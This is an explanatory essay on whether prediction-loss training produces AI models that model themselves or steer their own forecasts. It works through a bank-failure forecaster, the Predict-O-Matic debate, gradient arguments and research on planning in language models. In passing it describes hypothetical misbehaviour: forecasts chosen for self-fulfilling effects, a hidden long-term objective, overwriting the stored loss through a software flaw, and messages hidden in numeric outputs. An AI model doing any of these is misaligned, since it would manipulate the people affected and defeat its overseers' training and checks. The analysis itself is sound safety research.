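# Does training on a prediction loss select for models that model themselves?

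## What does it mean for a predictor to model itself?

In machine learning, a predictive model is a mathematical function that takes in information and outputs probabilities for what comes next, such as whether a borrower will default or which word follows in a sentence. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters in many small steps so that the probabilities fit a record of what happened.

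Most of that record has nothing to do with the model, but some of it may. Newspapers write about AI systems, developers train new models on text that older models produced, and people act on forecasts and so change the outcomes being forecast. AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether training on prediction alone could produce a system that represents itself, and whether such a system might choose its predictions for their consequences.

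### Scoring a forecast

The prediction loss measures how badly a model's probabilities fit what happened, and training lowers it. Suppose a forecaster gives a bank a 20% chance of failing within the year. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is 0.22 if the bank survives, which had a stated probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it fails. Squared error is the square of the difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, so it is 0.04 if the bank survives and 0.64 if it fails.

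Under both log loss and squared error, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 20%, the expected log loss is 0.50 for reporting 20%, 0.54 for reporting 10%, and 0.53 for reporting 30%. The expected squared error is 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.17 for reporting either 10% or 30%. More generally, if the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only where p equals q. For log loss the slope is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is also zero only where p equals q.

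Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss that developers use to train current language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next.

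The argument for honesty holds q fixed while p varies, so it assumes that the report does not influence the event. Economists worried about this assumption long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought economic forecasting was hopeless because a sufficiently authoritative forecast would change the economic activity it was about. This influence can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, while a prediction of heavy traffic can reduce traffic by sending drivers down another road. Until recently, the standard theory of machine learning assumed that a model's predictions did not affect the source of its data.

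*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) contrasts two cases. In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers, and its output cannot affect those answers. A stock forecaster that learns online can affect them if they arrive only after people have traded on its forecasts. For example, a widely trusted prediction that a share will be worthless in a week could bankrupt the company, and the forecaster would then be scored as correct.

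### Base models and later training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict recorded text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare it to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the procedure that collects text from the internet, filters it and cuts it into pieces for training. To predict the text well, the model has to represent much of the world the text comes from, which now includes AI systems.

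Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, often using text the model itself produced. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which grades a system's actions or their results with a number, called a reward, and adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Unlike a prediction loss, which compares the model's output with a recorded target, a reward needs no target and can depend on the output's effects.

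### The Predict-O-Matic

The dispute over self-modelling predictors took its familiar form in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski about a company with a powerful general-purpose prediction machine. The staff train the machine by adjusting it towards what it should have predicted. An intern notices that its forecasts may come true because people believe them. For example, if it predicts that stocks will rise, investors buy, and stocks rise. Some questions may have several forecasts that would each come true once announced, and the machine must somehow end up giving one of them.

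The intern's colleagues then disagree about how far the machine will drift towards prophecies of this kind. A mathematician answers that the learning procedure only pulls the machine's outputs towards past observations, which is much narrower than strategically pursuing reward. He adds that the machine may never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could instead keep cycling between forecasts. An economist prefers to think of the machine's insides as a prediction market, in which rival strategies gain influence by predicting correctly. A strategy can also gain influence by helping to cause an event that its rivals did not predict. Demski endorses none of his characters outright.

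The story matters in practice because some researchers hope to build advanced AI as an "oracle", which Oesterheld and colleagues describe as a system that makes forecasts about the world without pursuing goals in it. An oracle would lose much of that appeal if it chose its forecasts for their effects.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the worry assumes a kind of self-awareness that learning algorithms lack. He called them "Cartesian dualists", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because they keep the predictor separate from the world it predicts. An algorithm given data about itself searches that data for patterns as it would any other. The finished model may well contain an entry for something called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions, but it gives that entry no special treatment. Maxwell guessed that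 special treatment would require extra code to locate the machine within its own model of the world. He likened the machine to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work by observation. He offered the prize to the first commenter to explain clearly how such a dualist machine could go wrong.

Maxwell's introduction to the series, *Predictions & Self-awareness*, supports the thesis with the mirror test. Some animals see only a moving creature in the mirror, and others realise that the creature is them. Maxwell argues that the animals that pass match the reflection with an inborn sense of self, which evolution gave them for self-preservation. A predictor has no inborn sense of self, so it has nothing to match a reflection with. This is an analogy and not a result, and it works only if a sense of self can't be learned.

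Evan Hubinger, first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, commented that training favours simple models, and that a model with a detailed description of its own forecasting would store the same information twice, in the machinery that forecasts and in its knowledge of the world. A model that used one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that the training data are mostly not about the model, and that machinery can serve two purposes without the model recognising itself as an entity. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objected that a model that could reason about its own influence and find self-fulfilling forecasts would be right more often, so training would select for it. It emerged that Finnveden meant a model whose loss depends on what happens after its own forecasts, whereas Maxwell meant one that learns from situations and outcomes recorded beforehand. Finnveden agreed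 that a model of Maxwell's kind, frozen after training, was unlikely to search for self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Four senses of self-reference

Finnveden and Maxwell could settle their disagreement by specifying what the data were. Other disagreements in this debate arise because "models itself" can mean at least four things. A model that forecasts bank failures can illustrate how they differ. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used a bank run as his example. Suppose a regulator runs a model named Sentinel, which publishes a probability of failure for every bank in the country.

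Knowledge about the system is the least demanding of the four. Sentinel's training data include newspaper articles about Sentinel, from which it learns that depositors withdraw money after it publishes a high figure. It uses this fact the same way it uses interest rates. The model doesn't have to connect the Sentinel in the articles with the computation it is currently running, and an economist at another institution could know exactly the same thing.

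A model identifies itself when it treats a system in its world knowledge as the system doing the predicting. Suppose a model has learned that Sentinel's figures go public at noon. That knowledge is enough to answer a question about Sentinel's timetable. If the model also identifies itself as Sentinel, it can infer that the figure it is now computing will go public at noon.

Self-prediction means predicting one's own outputs or internal states, and a model can identify itself without being able to do this. Sentinel might represent itself correctly as Sentinel and still be unable to predict, without doing the whole calculation, whether it will give a certain bank 12% or 40%. Maxwell described the obstacle as a hall of mirrors. To predict its own next forecast in full detail, the machine would have to simulate itself, the simulated machine would have to do the same, and so on without end. He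 expected a working system to rely instead on a coarse description of itself, such as its past record. Self-prediction can also occur without self-identification. If engineers train Sentinel on a log of its own past figures, it may forecast the next entries very well while treating the log as one more series of numbers. Maxwell conceded to Hubinger that a model would easily predict labels it had made itself, and that this would not show that it was aware of itself.

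Steering means choosing an output because of its effect on later data, not because it fits the present target. Sentinel is not steering if it predicts that it will publish 12%, works out how depositors will react, allows for that reaction, and publishes 12% because the evidence supports that figure.

An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows what there would be to choose between. A newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers decide partly on that basis whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after the announcement is

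f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces 30%, the real probability becomes 24.6%. If it announces 70%, the real probability becomes 71.8%. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right. Each is a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is counted. An honest forecaster could give any of the three. The expected log loss is 0.33 for 10% and 90% but 0.67 for 60%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than one close to a coin toss. A forecaster that chose its announcement to minimize its own loss would therefore avoid 60%. It would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though announcing one of them would very probably ruin the bank.

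Machine learning researchers also call a network "self-referential" if it computes changes to its own weights (parameters) while it runs. Such a network need not represent its own behaviour or situation, and what a prediction loss rewards is a separate question.

### Rewarded, permitted, or happening anyway

The claim that a predictor "will" model itself can mean that training rewards self-modeling, that training allows it without rewarding it, or that some form of it occurs regardless of training.

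Training rewards a property if a model that has it gets a lower loss on the training data than an otherwise similar model without it. This is easiest to see for knowledge about the system. If the training data include bank runs that followed Sentinel's announcements, a model that has learned the link fits those data better.

Training permits a property if the loss is the same with or without it. Imagine two versions of Sentinel, both trained on bank records from before any such forecaster existed. One always reports what the balance sheets imply. The other does the same, except that when its own figure would move depositors, it reports whichever figure will make its loss lowest. The old records contain no such cases, so both versions have the same training loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about language models, which might be anything from a loose collection of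 heuristics to an agent that minimises its own loss. They warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict, it could do anything on inputs unlike its training data. Even when the loss is equal, training might produce the self-identifying model more often, and Hubinger's argument from simplicity gives a reason why. Whether gradient descent, the usual method for making the small adjustments, itself favours steering depends on what its formula contains when the data are fixed.

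A predictor can affect what it predicts without a reward or a self-model. The first version of Sentinel, which contains only balance sheets, can publish an honest 70% and start a run, because a finished forecaster's figures can affect events as long as people see them. In his comments on Maxwell's post, Demski distinguished a tendency towards self-fulfilling prophecies from making such prophecies in order to lower the loss, though he thought the line between them was blurry. He described a person who often asks the machine what he is going to do and tends to do what it predicts. The predictions make his behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new regularities, and its next predictions make his behaviour more regular still. This produces a self-fulfilling pattern that the learning algorithm never searched for.

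## What does gradient descent reward when the training data are fixed?

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from their current values. It can favour steering, or any kind of self-model, only if that property affects the loss. When the dataset is fixed, no term in the loss formula depends on anything that the model's predictions cause.

### One update, step by step

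Developers would like to minimise the average loss over all the cases the model might meet, weighted by how likely each one is. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this the expected risk. For a classifier scored only as right or wrong, it is the probability of a wrong answer. Developers can't compute the expected risk because they have only a sample of cases, so they minimise the empirical risk, the average loss over the examples they have collected. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review article, describes the sample as n independently drawn input-output pairs. The form of the prediction function stays the same throughout, and only its parameters vary.

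For a model with parameters θ, the empirical risk is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction for it, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and ℓ is the loss on one example.

To make an update, the training program first draws some examples from the dataset and computes the model's loss on them. It then differentiates that loss with respect to each parameter, which means working out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed put. These slopes together form the gradient. Finally the program moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

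new θ = θ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the drawn examples).

Here ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to θ, and η is the step size.

Because the program draws its examples at random, researchers call the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that most researchers trace it to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro, although several communities later reinvented it under other names. In its purest form, the method uses one random example per update. This works because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each example gives some information about how to lower the total loss. Developers of large models usually average the gradient over a batch of many examples.

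Gradient descent differentiates the training loss with respect to the model's parameters, θ, and treats the inputs, the outcomes, the list of examples and the chance of drawing each one as constants. If the outcomes depended on the model, the full derivative would also include a data-shift term for that influence, which the ordinary update rule omits. With a fixed dataset that term is zero, so the rule gives the exact gradient of the training loss.

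### Ten banks

Suppose that the regulator's engineers train Sentinel, the bank-failure model, on an archive of ten troubled banks, seven of which failed. To keep the arithmetic small, this Sentinel has a single parameter θ and gives every bank the same probability of failure,

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. For a bank with outcome y (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the slope of the log loss with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives p − y, and averaging over the ten banks gives p − 0.7.

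Training starts at θ = 0, where Sentinel forecasts 50%. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so with a step size of 1 the first update raises θ to 0.2.

| Updates made | θ | Forecast p | Gradient (p − 0.7) | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | −0.200 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 55.0% | −0.150 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 58.7% | −0.113 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 61.4% | −0.086 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.779 | 68.5% | −0.015 | 0.611 |
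| Limit | 0.847 | 70.0% | 0 | 0.611 |

The updates shrink as the forecast approaches 70%, the share of banks in the archive that failed. Drawing one bank at a time would give the same slope on average, but with more noise. At θ = 0, a failed bank gives a slope of −0.5 and a surviving bank gives +0.5. Since seven of the ten failed, the average is again −0.2.

Now suppose depositors panic at high forecasts, so that any bank for which Sentinel published 99% would certainly fail. Sentinel's log loss on such a bank would be 0.01, far below the 0.611 it reaches on the archive. If the engineers ran the training again on the same archive, the first gradient would still be 0.5 − 0.7, and the second 0.55 − 0.7. Every row of the table would stay the same, because the 0.7 comes from the archive and the depositors' reaction isn't part of the calculation.

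Training would also undo the panic strategy if Sentinel started with it. A forecast of 99% has a mean loss of 1.39 on the archive, because three of the banks survived. The gradient there is 0.99 − 0.7 = +0.29, so the next update lowers the forecast.

A much larger Sentinel could learn a good theory of bank runs from richer records, which might lower its loss by explaining why some of the archived banks failed. But Sentinel couldn't lower its training loss by causing a run, because those banks had failed or survived before training began.

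### A self-model that changes no prediction

Steering is one use of a self-model, but a model might also represent itself without steering. To see what training does with such a representation, give Sentinel a second parameter, φ:

p = sigmoid(θ + φs),

where s is 1 if Sentinel will publish its forecast for the bank and 0 if it won't. This is a very small self-model. The input s represents a fact about Sentinel's own situation, and φ determines how much that fact changes the forecast.

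The archive dates from before Sentinel existed, so s is 0 for all ten banks. The slope of the loss with respect to φ is the average of (p − y)s, so it is zero too. If φ starts at 2, it is still 2 after a million updates.

The same argument works for a model of any size. Divide its parameters into those of the self-model, φ, and all the rest. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to φ is the average over the examples of

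(slope of the loss with respect to the prediction) × (slope of the prediction with respect to φ).

If small changes to φ don't change any prediction on the dataset, the second factor is zero for every example, so the gradient on φ is also zero. This holds however wrong the predictions are, and for both log loss and squared error.

Many developers add weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the parameters. A penalty of (λ/2)φ² has a slope of λφ, so when the loss itself contributes nothing, the update becomes

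new φ = (1 − ηλ)φ.

If ηλ is 0.001, φ shrinks to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 updates and to less than 1% after 5,000. Weight decay also pulls θ toward zero, but the gradient of the prediction loss on the archive opposes it. With a step size of 1, the forecast settles at 69.9% instead of 70%.

Weight decay would shrink the weights that encode an unused self-model, but it would do the same to a rule about banks in a country that the training data never mention. So neither the prediction loss nor weight decay penalizes self-models specifically. An unused self-model also takes up some of the network's limited capacity. If the units that hold it could help to predict something in the data, gradient descent will repurpose them. In a network with spare capacity and no weight decay, an unused self-model could survive indefinitely.

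The loss also does nothing to build a self-model of this kind. Training usually starts from random parameters, which are very unlikely to contain a working self-model. Gradient descent builds a complicated mechanism when partial versions of it already lower the loss, or when the mechanism is a by-product of something else that lowers the loss. Hubinger asked in the comments on Maxwell's post why a system would build any model of itself if the data contained nothing about that system. His argument that simplicity favours self-identification applies only to data that describe the system.

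In a thought experiment about what a network knows merely by being that network, Maxwell imagined hiding some of a trained network's weights and having it predict them from the other weights in the same layer. He expected it to do terribly, because nobody had trained it for that task. Hubinger replied that this was the wrong task, because a network may understand how it makes predictions without understanding its own weights. The thought experiment still fits the zero-gradient argument. A network's weights determine all its predictions, but the training loss doesn't measure whether the network can predict those weights, so gradient descent rewards knowledge of them only if it helps predict something in the dataset.

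The argument assumes that the self-model affects no training prediction, which may not be true. If three of the archived banks had s = 1, the slope on φ would be zero only if Sentinel's forecasts for those three were right on average. Otherwise training would adjust φ to correct the error. Parameters can also serve several purposes. If training on the archive shapes parameters that predict how depositors react to credit-rating agencies' announcements, Sentinel might later use the same parameters to represent the effect of its own announcements, although no training example rewarded that use.

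### Selection and control

Demski, who wrote the Predict-O-Matic story, gives a more general account of why training doesn't plan ahead. In *Selection vs Control*, he argues that people use the word "optimisation" for two things.

A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs its choice. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that might test many combinations of weights for a neural network. The search can return to any candidate, a candidate's quality doesn't depend on which ones the search tried earlier, and only the final output matters.

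A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering but follows only one path. Each turn matters in itself and also changes which turns the missile can make later.

When the training data are fixed, earlier updates affect only which parameters gradient descent tries next, not how good any setting is. On the archive of ten banks, θ = 0.847 has a loss of 0.611 whether training reached it from 0 or from 4. Gradient descent can look like control because each update starts from where the last one ended. Demski concludes that this kind of local search still fits the distinction between selection and control, since every option remains available and the search just tries nearby ones. He places SGD firmly among selection processes, even though its feedback is imperfect.

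Each SGD update adjusts the parameters to fit the examples just drawn. No term in the update represents how the change will affect later examples or later training runs. Maxwell noted in the comments on his post that SGD does not take into account hypothetical future rounds of SGD on hypothetical future datasets. SGD therefore has no mechanism for accepting a loss now in exchange for a gain later, which a controller can have good reason to do, as a chess player does when sacrificing a piece.

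In *Partial Agency*, Demski extends the point to an imagined network that could tamper with its later training examples, making one question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Suppose the manipulation adds 0.05 to the loss on the first question and subtracts 0.50 from the loss on the second. The total loss falls by 0.45, so a process that minimised the total would keep the manipulation. SGD, however, penalises the parameters responsible for the worse first answer. On the second question, it rewards the parameters that took advantage of it being easier, but gives no special credit to those that made it easier.

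Manipulation could still survive if the same parameters happened to produce both the manipulative first answer and the easy later one. Demski thinks this would be fragile, because other parts of the network may be just as able to give the easy answer. They would share the reward without being penalised for the manipulation, while parts that answered the first question honestly would keep growing stronger. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which explicitly tracks how useful a strategy is across time. He labelled the essay "very rough intuitions" and asked whether anyone could formalise the argument, so it is weaker support than the derivation for fixed data. If the later question is already stored, no answer to the first can make it easier, regardless of how credit would have been divided.

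A follow-up essay, *IID vs Myopia*, distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. Demski calls a learner myopic, in the strictest sense, if it chooses each output only for the next reward. Such a learner won't sacrifice one answer to improve its score on another, but it might still choose a self-fulfilling prophecy, because that improves its score on the same answer. With a fixed dataset, neither strategy helps during training, because the present outcome and all later ones are already recorded.

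Demski doubts that his distinction is complete. He counts natural selection as selection, even though it happens live in the world, as control does. He also notes that selection processes often produce controllers, as when engineers train a neural network in a physics simulation to control a robot. So the short-sightedness of SGD doesn't imply that the model it produces will be short-sighted. Planning can lower the loss on a fixed dataset if it helps the model fit the records. For instance, a model that predicts the next move in recorded chess games will do better if it can work out what strong players were planning.

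### Where the outcomes come from

Finnveden objected that training would select a model able to find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell replied with the same distinction: "Selection, not control." SGD searches for parameters that minimise a loss over a dataset, so a bad prediction counts against a model only if the dataset includes the example being predicted.

Finnveden traced their disagreement to the difference between offline learning, where the outcomes are recorded before training starts, and online learning, where they come after the machine's predictions. He agreed that offline training would produce a "pretty dualistic" model, in Maxwell's sense.

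They then discussed online training. Finnveden described a cruder algorithm that randomly changes the model after every prediction, making larger changes when the prediction is worse. He was fairly confident that, with unlimited training time, this kind of trial and error would end up looking for fixed points. He was less sure about SGD, since it "calculates the gradient while assuming that the data stays constant". Maxwell thought the cruder algorithm sounded a lot like SGD, and Finnveden replied that it wouldn't follow the gradient.

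Maxwell argued that SGD wouldn't simulate the future to find the feedback and include it in the loss. Finnveden replied that it wouldn't have to, because the feedback was part of the training procedure, so training would teach the model to exploit it. He added that engineers can use SGD for reinforcement learning, with a reward for each prediction that comes true. Maxwell answered, "Fair enough, I was thinking about supervised learning."

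This doesn't refute Maxwell's position for fixed data. For online data, what training rewards depends on both where the outcomes come from and whether the update gives the model credit for influencing them. Finnveden's random search would give that credit, and so would reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions. An ordinary gradient step on a prediction loss doesn't, because it treats each outcome as a constant, even if the model caused it by announcing its prediction.

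Finnveden also pointed out that engineers could easily stop training on fixed data without realizing it. They might have the model forecast the future, wait to see what happens, and train it on the result, believing that this was no different from training on recorded data. But the model's forecasts could change the outcomes used to judge them, so a question might have several correct answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it.

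### What the archive leaves open

The training loss doesn't measure how a model performs on cases unlike those in the archive. For example, versions of the two-parameter Sentinel with φ = 0, φ = 2 and φ = −2 all reach a loss of 0.611 on the ten banks. When the regulator begins to publish the forecasts, s becomes 1. The version with φ = 0 still forecasts 70%, while those with φ = 2 and φ = −2 forecast 94.5% and 24%. Any of these forecasts might suit the new situation or cause a disaster, and the archive contains no evidence about which.

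Weight decay would push φ towards 0 in all three versions, but only because it penalises large parameter values. It would still shrink φ if publication made failures more common, so that φ = 2 gave the right forecast.

Developers minimise empirical risk in the hope that expected risk will also be low, which is reasonable when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A bank whose depositors have read Sentinel's forecast comes from a different source. Demski gives a more worrying version in *Partial Agency*. A trained model might be an inner optimiser, a system that pursues its own objective. It could answer every training question as a short-sighted predictor would while having a long-term objective, even if training never gave it an opportunity to manipulate anything.

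The argument also assumes that the model can't change the recorded answers. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the same essay that these answers are stored in a computer's memory. A model might acquire the objective of lowering the stored value of the loss. If it were capable enough, it could then output a string that exploited a software flaw to overwrite either the loss or the correct answer. Another commenter agreed that this was possible but said he would be very surprised to see it. An objective about memory locations requires a complex model of the computer, and he expected training to find objectives that were simpler to specify. Dai replied that a simpler objective would fit the data less well, so enough further training might still lead to the complex one.

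The gradient wouldn't guide a model towards such an attack, because the program differentiates the loss as the code defines it, and that definition doesn't include the value an attack would leave in memory. The model would have to find the attack through abilities and objectives that training had favoured because they helped it predict the recorded answers.

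## Does a fixed dataset reward a model for anticipating its own later computation?

Sentinel makes one forecast per bank, without reusing computation from its other forecasts. A language model makes a prediction at every word of a document, and its computation at each word can draw on its computation at earlier words. Training on a fixed dataset can therefore also reward the model for computation at one word that helps it predict a later one.

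### Two words

For a sequence of just two words, x₁ and x₂, the log loss is

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁).

The second term depends on the probability the model gives to the second word after reading the first. Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, so the first word in this term comes from the dataset, whatever the model predicted. When a finished model writes its own text, it picks a word according to its probabilities and continues from there. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that people often conflate these two phases and should treat them separately.

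Suppose an archive contains two-word notices from bank branches. Half read "Closed permanently", a quarter read "Open today", and a quarter read "Open tomorrow". A model might exaggerate the chance of "Closed" because the word after it is always "permanently" and therefore easy to predict.

| Probability given to "Closed" | Mean loss, first word | Mean loss, second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
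| 50% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |
| 90% | 1.204 | 0.347 | 1.551 |

The exaggeration raises the first loss and doesn't change the second, because half the notices in the archive still begin with "Open". Notices written by the 90% version would have a much more predictable second word (a mean loss of 0.069), but L doesn't measure how predictable the model's own text would be.

For the same reason, a model can't use its predictions to pass itself messages. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay about whether language models look ahead, gave an example with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. One part of a model has to predict the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part has to predict the eleventh. The first part could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second part would only have to add 34 and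 55. Under teacher forcing, the second part reads the 55 in the dataset instead, so the trick doesn't help it and makes the first prediction less accurate. Training that instead grades text the model has generated can reward such messages.

The model does have another channel. On the way to a prediction, a network computes intermediate numbers called activations. Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets later positions in the text read the activations from earlier ones. If h₁ stands for the activations computed before the first word, the loss becomes

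L = −log p(x₁ | h₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁, h₁).

Now h₁ appears in both terms, so gradient descent adjusts it to reduce the loss on both words. The probabilities the model outputs for x₁ appear only in the first term. Training therefore fits the outputs to the present word, but fits the internal states to later words as well.

This can make the first prediction worse. Suppose h₁ has room for only one of two calculations. The first would lower the first word's loss by 0.02, and the second would lower the second word's loss by 0.30. Gradient descent on the total loss favours the second. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that models will sacrifice some accuracy on the next word for accuracy later in the text. Commenters added that this depends on limited capacity, since a network with enough room could do both calculations. The first prediction is less accurate here because h₁ leaves out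 a calculation that would have improved it. The model still has no reason to bias that prediction towards "Closed".

In Demski's example of a network that tampers with later questions, the network could help its later predictions only through its answers, and training did not reward that help. Within a single sequence, earlier computation can help later predictions through the activations, and the gradient flows back through them to the parameters that provided the help.

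Teacher forcing can also remove the reward for looking ahead. In a maze where only the first junction offers a choice and every later step follows the corridor, a model has to work out the whole route to choose correctly at the junction. But during training, the model is given the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can learn to follow corridors without learning to find routes. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat" and argue that it leaves the early words of an answer harder to learn. In tasks like this, training on a fixed dataset can fail to produce planning even though planning would lower the loss.

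### Blocking the later gradient

Researchers had found that they could often predict a model's later words from its earlier activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested two explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes things at one position that are useless there but will help at later positions. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the model computes only what helps it predict the next word, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too.

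To tell these apart, imagine that each position i has its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, and write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient is then a double sum,

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ.

Only the terms with j > i reward pre-caching, because they train each position to help predict later words. The terms with j = i train it for its own word. Wu and colleagues trained some models, which they called myopic, without the j > i terms. Later positions in these models could still read earlier activations, but the program used a stop-gradient, treating those activations as constants when it computed the slopes. If a myopic model predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

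Their first task made pre-caching almost necessary. At each of 64 positions, the model read a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. The target was usually x, but with probability p it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small model does best by computing and storing one sine at each position, even though that sine never helps at its own position. The ordinary two-layer models learned to do this. Their error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary models stored the sines even when p was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines were never used.

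Multiplication gave a similar result. The researchers padded the numbers with zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave the model with spare computation. Extra padding made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic one substantially less accurate. Training rewarded only the ordinary model for working on the problem while it predicted zeros.

The effect was much smaller on English. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context, without any training signal for preparing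 ahead. The researchers also estimated that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on the present token by only 0.02.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters), the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because the researchers started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the models having to unlearn that training in a short run. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, but those experiments were informal and the essay gives no figures.

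Nothing in these experiments requires the model to represent itself. The stored sine is information about the input, and the model can store it at one position without predicting there what its later computation will output. The sine serves as useful memory, even though gradient descent shaped it for later use.

Some computation that looks like preparation for later tokens may be a side effect of shared parameters. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that helps at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates this effect from pre-caching by splitting the gradient for a given activation into three parts. The direct part comes from the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from the loss at later positions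 that use the activation. The shared part comes from training signals that bypass the activation but change the parameters that compute it.

They applied the method to a model trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Such models learn to represent the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct part had no clear effect (a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74, on the researchers' scale of influence). The pre-cached part had a small positive effect (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91). So finding information about the future in a model's activations doesn't show that training put it there because it helps with later predictions.

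### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyme is a harder case because a model may represent words that it has yet to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote poetry. They found that before starting a line, the model represents candidate rhymes for its end, and that these candidates shape the words leading up to it. In an example from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet about a carrot ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit".

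*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme before it begins the line. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. Evidence of the first stage alone would be weak, because a model could represent a rhyme without using it.

Ma and Rui found this difference in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They used simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and these worked better on larger models in all three families they tested (Qwen, Gemma and Llama). They then altered the activations to see whether the rhyme changed. Only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, depended on the information at the line break.

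Other interventions have had wider effects. In *What's the plan?*, which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a suitable vector to the activations at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports similar changes in Qwen models after the researchers suppressed the original rhyme's features at the same position, but the rhyme switched only in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To measure how much of the plan the middle words carried, the researchers also gave an unaltered model the middle words from an altered run. It returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% after the original middle words.

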